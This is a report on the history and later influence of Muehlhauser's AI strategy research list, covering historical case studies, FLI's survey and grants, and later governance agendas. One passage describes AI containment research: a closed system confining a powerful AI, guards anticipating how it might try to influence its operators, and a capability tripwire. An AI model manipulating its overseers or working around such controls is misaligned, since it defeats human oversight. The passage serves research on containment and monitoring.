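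How far software can substitute for hardware depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in about fifteen months through better algorithms alone. At 1.6 times a year, it would take almost five years. Limits on access to chips would therefore delay developers much less under the newer, sixfold estimate, unless developers also need those chips to discover the algorithms.

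### Planning decades ahead

*Can we know what to do about AI?* began in 2013 as an attempt to build the best case against MIRI. Muehlhauser asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop the objection that nobody can know so far in advance what to do about AI. If the objection holds, broad measures such as improving decision-making institutions are more likely to help than MIRI's mathematical research.

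Muehlhauser and Sinick chose cases by brainstorming examples of people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. Sinick narrowed the criteria in discussion with readers. Californian building codes were a poor match because earthquakes had happened before, and Sinick preferred people who had pushed for a specific outcome, such as preventing overpopulation, to those with a general aim, such as a stronger economy.

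One reader objected that many of the candidates were famous for their foresight or their impact, which made the ratio of successes to failures almost meaningless. Sinick replied that "meaningless" was too strong and that the project was not simply counting successes and failures. That answer is fair if the aim is to learn how planning goes wrong, but it leaves donors without the figure they would most like to have, which is how often such efforts work. Another reader suggested the rams that navies fitted to warships in the late nineteenth century, a forgotten mistake of the kind that a list of celebrated predictions leaves out.

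Muehlhauser published the initial findings that September, after only a few cases, and drew no confident conclusion:

- Arrhenius modelled the climate surprisingly well in 1896 but expected emissions to grow slowly and warming to be good for people. Anyone who had acted on his forecast might have burned more coal.
- Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about the medium-term dangers of automation. Sinick judged these fears naive, even by the standards of what Wiener could have known.
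- *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about population and resources, surprised Sinick, who had expected to find failed predictions. After reading it, Sinick concluded that it made no significant ones that had turned out wrong, and that critics and defenders alike had misrepresented it.

Arrhenius's case is the most worrying of these for MIRI, because his physics was largely right and his advice would still have been harmful. A researcher who correctly predicts powerful AI could likewise be wrong about which interventions help.

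In 2015, Grace wrote case studies of Szilard and the Asilomar conference for MIRI, although Sinick had thought Szilard's secret patent unlikely to shed much light on the question. These are the closest thing to a continuation of the list's historical work, but both subjects were already among the 2013 candidates.

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it the following year and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. The secrecy probably achieved little, because Szilard did not yet know which element would work, and chemists in Berlin independently discovered the fission of uranium in 1938. Szilard then asked other physicists to withhold their results, but a group in Paris published anyway. In 1940, American researchers did withhold measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor, while German scientists rejected graphite and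 struggled to obtain heavy water. Szilard's later, narrower request may have done more good than the early patent, although historians disagree about how close Germany was to a bomb.

At Asilomar in 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed to match the containment of each recombinant DNA experiment to its estimated danger. Many researchers had already observed a voluntary pause for several months. The episode is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but it doesn't tell us much about planning decades ahead, because the experiments were already possible and the feared accident could have happened within a year or two.

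Neither case transfers easily to AI. Szilard needed the silence of a few dozen physicists who mostly shared his fear of Hitler, and the biologists at Asilomar worked largely on public grants, before there was much of a biotechnology industry to lose money from a pause. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and a pause by one can help its rivals. The biologists could also loosen their rules as safe experiments accumulated, whereas the first serious failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to revise the rules. The two cases still support the fairly modest conclusion that restraint is easier when the group is small, the request is specific and the people concerned can see the danger for themselves.

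### Would governments monitor, restrict or take over AI projects?

A 2026 dispute suggests that these three options are too few. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

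The Pentagon was penalizing Anthropic for wanting to limit the Pentagon's use of its AI, not restricting the company to make AI safer. The historical cases that MIRI considered offer little guidance, because in most of them the people worried about a technology were asking the state for help or trying to keep a secret from an enemy. Anthropic still owned its models and kept releasing new ones, so this was not a takeover. But the majority's reasoning treats a company's control over its own AI as a threat, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify taking that control away. A forecaster putting this question to a panel today would need a fourth option, in which the state leaves the project in private hands and uses its power as a customer to remove the developer's limits.

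## How later research agendas used the list and departed from it

In its 2015 paper *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, asked how likely major governments were to "monitor, shut down, or nationalize" serious attempts at general AI. FLI thanks Muehlhauser in the introduction for his "list of potential strategic research projects". This survey and Grace's reading group are the clearest cases of later work that drew on the 2014 list.

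FLI also thanks several other contributors and doesn't say who supplied which question, but at least one came from Muehlhauser. Grace had already copied "What are some concrete AI paths to influence over world affairs?" from his list into *Superintelligence 8*, and FLI repeats it word for word. A second, on better measures of general intelligence, is very likely his too, since Grace and FLI both propose it and name the same five researchers to build on, starting with Legg and Yudkowsky.

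Muehlhauser proposed both studies to help people choose a broad course of action, but FLI lists them under security, as aids to designing a closed computer system that confines a powerful AI. The scenarios help guards anticipate how the AI might try to influence its human operators. The measure of intelligence could serve as a tripwire, triggering an alarm when a system's general ability passes a set level.

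The forecasting section stays closer to the original purpose. Its first item is a broad study of civilizational competence, on the scale of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a book about failures in complex systems. The next item is whether most early AI scientists really expected human-level machines soon, a question Muehlhauser took up himself in 2016. FLI also wanted to know how much those scientists thought about safety. They published little on it, which is odd if they thought about it a lot. If they hardly thought about it, their successors may not take it seriously either.

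FLI suggests cases to study for several questions. To learn whether a large, innovative project can stay secret, it suggests studying the Manhattan Project, Bletchley Park, Bitcoin and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. For international cooperation, it suggests Concorde, the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station. It also proposes forecasting tournaments with five-year and ten-year horizons, to see whether what makes people good at short-term prediction still matters over a decade.

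One suggestion uses the history of mathematics to study an intelligence explosion. Grace and Paul Christiano had found that the time mathematicians take to resolve a conjecture roughly follows an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. About half of all conjectures are therefore resolved within a century and half of the remainder in the next, so an old conjecture is no more likely to be resolved next year than a new one. FLI hoped that further analysis would show how much time adding people saves in solving a problem. This matters for AI because a developer can run many copies of a system at once, but some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones.

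The policy section has fewer cases but offers criteria for comparing proposals. A good policy should reduce risk without stifling useful technology. Governments must be able to check compliance with it and enforce it, the people whose support it needs must be willing to adopt it, and it must be able to change with circumstances.

### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the survey to guide applicants for its first research grants. The *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) calls the survey FLI's "most comprehensive list of example research questions" and warns that it is incomplete. Muehlhauser had written his strategy questions for students looking for a topic, whereas FLI wanted academics and other non-profit researchers who could submit a budget and a proposal of up to 15 pages. Reviewers were to judge each project by its expected benefit per dollar.

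FLI expected to spend about a fifth of the money on policy and half on computer science. It offered grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for centres on AI policy and forecasting. A centre would mainly look for the policies that did best on the survey's criteria, which would require forecasting how AI would develop under each policy.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom received $1.5 million of this for a strategic research centre. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310, which, with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

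The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describe three strategy projects:

- AI Impacts would compare the brain with supercomputers, using a benchmark of how quickly a machine can follow links in a large network. It would also collect cases of abrupt technological progress, to judge whether AI might advance in a sudden jump.
- A second team would model how to divide money between near-term and long-term safety work when nobody knows how soon human-level AI will arrive. Near-term work has to happen now if it is to happen at all, but people are better at solving problems that are close at hand, so work aimed at a distant system may miss its target.
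- A third would draw fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it, for the ways people might build superintelligence. The team would then calculate how much a measure such as compulsory safety features would help.

All three could affect decisions, but the awards are weak evidence that the list drew new people in. Grace had written a project guide with Muehlhauser, and MIRI had already planned to leave most strategy work to Bostrom's institute.

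An exchange on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, suggests that the list was not very well known. Someone asked for a strategy counterpart to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that gave machine-learning researchers specific problems to work on. The first person to answer recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and a short 2015 piece by the researcher Daniel Dewey, and added that Bostrom's new centre might usefully produce such a document. Someone else linked to Muehlhauser's list. The first person, though familiar with the literature, either didn't remember the list or thought it a poor fit.

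### Was the field ready for a list?

Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, argued in 2017 that few of the important questions could yet be delegated. Flynn's examples included how to prevent an arms race and whether one power or several would end up with advanced AI. Such questions are poorly defined and depend on one another, so a capable researcher may not know where to start. Someone first has to break them down into questions that ordinary researchers can take on, which Flynn called disentanglement research. Lobbyists and officials would not have much to do until the answers led to policy recommendations.

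Flynn had tried disentanglement research without success and thought that the only good sign of talent for it was past success at it. Most people who wanted to help would therefore have to wait. Flynn advised them to build skills and seek influential jobs, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. In the meantime, Flynn thought only three or four recommendations were safe to make to governments, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

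Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave an example of a question that needed disentangling: how might AI plausibly develop, and how does the right policy differ in each case? AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or leap from roughly present-day ability to superhuman ability at nearly everything. With a good set of scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third. Garfinkel thought terms such as "AGI" were still too vague for that.

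Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left and how much the answers would help. Whether a list like Muehlhauser's is worth writing depends on those same two things. Muehlhauser also commented on a draft, but Flynn doesn't name who held which view.

Some readers of the finished post doubted that thinking should come so far ahead of practice. One reader with experience of the medical establishment predicted that ten clever outsiders asked to theorize about it would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. Another warned that governments would make AI policy anyway, and that advisers who arrived early would keep their influence. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", but the label doesn't indicate what Flynn would change.

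A defender of the list can reply that a bounded study may settle one part of a confused problem even if the rest stays unresolved. The items on hardware and software support this reply, since a government deciding whether to limit access to chips can use an estimate of algorithmic progress without a complete theory of AI development.

The item on paths to influence supports Flynn. It is close to Garfinkel's example, and Grace and Muehlhauser leave the hardest step, judging plausibility, largely to the researcher. The item on measures of intelligence has a similar problem, because a researcher must decide what "general intelligence" means for a non-human agent before measuring it. The item on civilizational competence is somewhere in between. The whole question is too vague to give to a student, but a student could manage a single case, such as Szilard's attempts at secrecy.

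Clear questions can also be unhelpful, as with the proposal to measure particles between the stars. Flynn's objection therefore applies to some of the most important items but does not justify postponing the rest. A student choosing from the list would do best to study a quantity that matters in most scenarios.

### New readers and new questions

Later agendas partly overlap with the list, but this is poor evidence of borrowing, because anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument would arrive at many of the same questions. Dewey's 2015 introduction to the field was for students. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey had helped FLI run its grant round and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale and FHI, set out a programme in a 2017 talk, a year before he published his governance agenda.

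Holden Karnofsky wrote *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) as a leader of Open Philanthropy. In 2026, the research organization Forethought published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list made up mainly of things to build.

| Agenda | Intended readers | Help with method | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Students | Divides the field into three areas | Strategy shows which technical work is most relevant |
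| Dafoe | People with almost any skill | Names methods, such as surveys and models of races | Findings show where a race might leave too little time for safety |
| Karnofsky | Talented generalists | Suggests ways to start and a test of personal fit | Each answer would justify particular spending |
| Forethought | Founders of new organizations | Suggests first steps for some projects | The reader decides whether to start the project |

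Dewey's three areas are technical foresight, strategy and system design. Technical foresight is the study of what superintelligent machines might be like, and would include Muehlhauser's questions about measuring intelligence. System design is the technical work that MIRI had kept for itself. Dewey thought this work could be especially valuable if superintelligence arrived surprisingly early, when there would be little time to turn a strategy into working machines.

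Dafoe gave much more attention to competition between countries than Muehlhauser's list did. A draft of his agenda, which Flynn quotes, compares the field to planning a city. In this comparison, some researchers study the price and strength of steel, which stands for the technical landscape. Others study the conflicting aims of developers and residents, design an ideal plan, or write the actual rules.

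In the talk, Dafoe explained why the technical problem of making AI safe might depend on politics. It may be fairly easy if developers have time to test the final system, much as companies test drugs, but almost impossible if they don't. If so, the danger comes mainly from a race that makes them cut corners. Dafoe also asked what countries without a Google or an Amazon would do, and what voting rule should govern an organization that controls a superintelligence.

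Dafoe also had a useful rule for choosing historical cases. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so a researcher who wants to prevent deaths should study wars like those. The same reasoning would favour case studies of the worst technological dangers over the most common ones. Dafoe's programme leaves out human enhancement and keeps the size of the future only as a reason to care. Dafoe roughly calculates that a billion people living sustainably for a billion years would add up to 10,000 trillion lives.

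**Regulation and institutions.** By the time Barnard and Robertson wrote *AI governance and strategy*, the European Union had passed its AI Act and the questions had become much more specific. Barnard and Robertson ask, for example, who will sit on the EU's AI board and whether companies could cheat safety tests as Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. They especially want statistical studies of how much a new regulator or a set of voluntary standards reduces accidents in an industry, though they admit that good data are scarce and natural experiments hard to find. Muehlhauser wanted bounded questions like these, which researchers can work on without first settling how superintelligence will arrive.

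Karnofsky starts from what a funder would do with the answer. If aligning AI with human intentions is very hard, funders should spend money on spreading that message and getting developers to cooperate. If it is fairly easy, they might instead speed up the countries or companies most likely to use AI wisely. Karnofsky also asks what technical result would deserve a $1 billion prize. The questions extend to funders' investments because, on a $10 billion fund, an extra percentage point of return each year for a decade would be worth more than $1 billion.

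Karnofsky agrees with Flynn that few people can make progress on such questions, but thinks people can find out whether they are suited to the work without a large commitment. He suggests that readers first imagine spending a day on a question, then learn the background and try a real day, aiming for at least two hours of solid work. The next stage is about 60 hours over four weeks. Someone who gets stuck can stop at any point, usually without having left a job. Flynn had also encouraged people who were unsure of their ability to try such a question and see how they did, but without suggesting stages or stopping points.

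Karnofsky considers narrow studies reasonable, especially as practice, but prefers to attempt the large question directly, because a rough answer shows which details matter and others can then improve them. His example is a report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing it with biological brains. Separate studies later examined parts of the report. The risk is that few people take up the work. One reader began a series on whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was a suitable research area for newcomers. But a commenter who was considering grants for such work had met many people who wanted others to try and few who had made a substantial effort themselves.

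Muehlhauser, by then a funder of AI governance work, had also become interested in larger questions. Karnofsky reports that he and Muehlhauser used the name "AI deployment problem" for the question of when and how to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close competitors are. Karnofsky thought research on this could reveal steps that companies and governments should already be taking. Muehlhauser still looked to other industries for precedents, and in an EA Forum post he traced "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection, from military strategy to nuclear reactors and chemical plants.

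For several topics on Muehlhauser's list, Forethought proposes setting up an organization rather than doing a study. Instead of a study of past predictions, it proposes a service that would score public figures on whether their claims and promises came true. Muehlhauser asked how much of the cosmic endowment people could use, while Forethought is concerned with who will control it and proposes an institute for space governance. It is less confident about this project than the others, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion. An earlier series on Forethought's site tags each idea with the skills it needs, a useful feature kept from the project guides.

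Forethought also wants AI systems to do strategy research. It thinks that having capable AI strategists even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal, and that funders should be ready to spend well over $100 million on running them. Good training data are hard to produce because strategic questions rarely have checkable answers. House and Muehlhauser faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure success in philosophy. Forethought suggests collecting human ratings of arguments, perhaps from graduate students in philosophy and similar fields.
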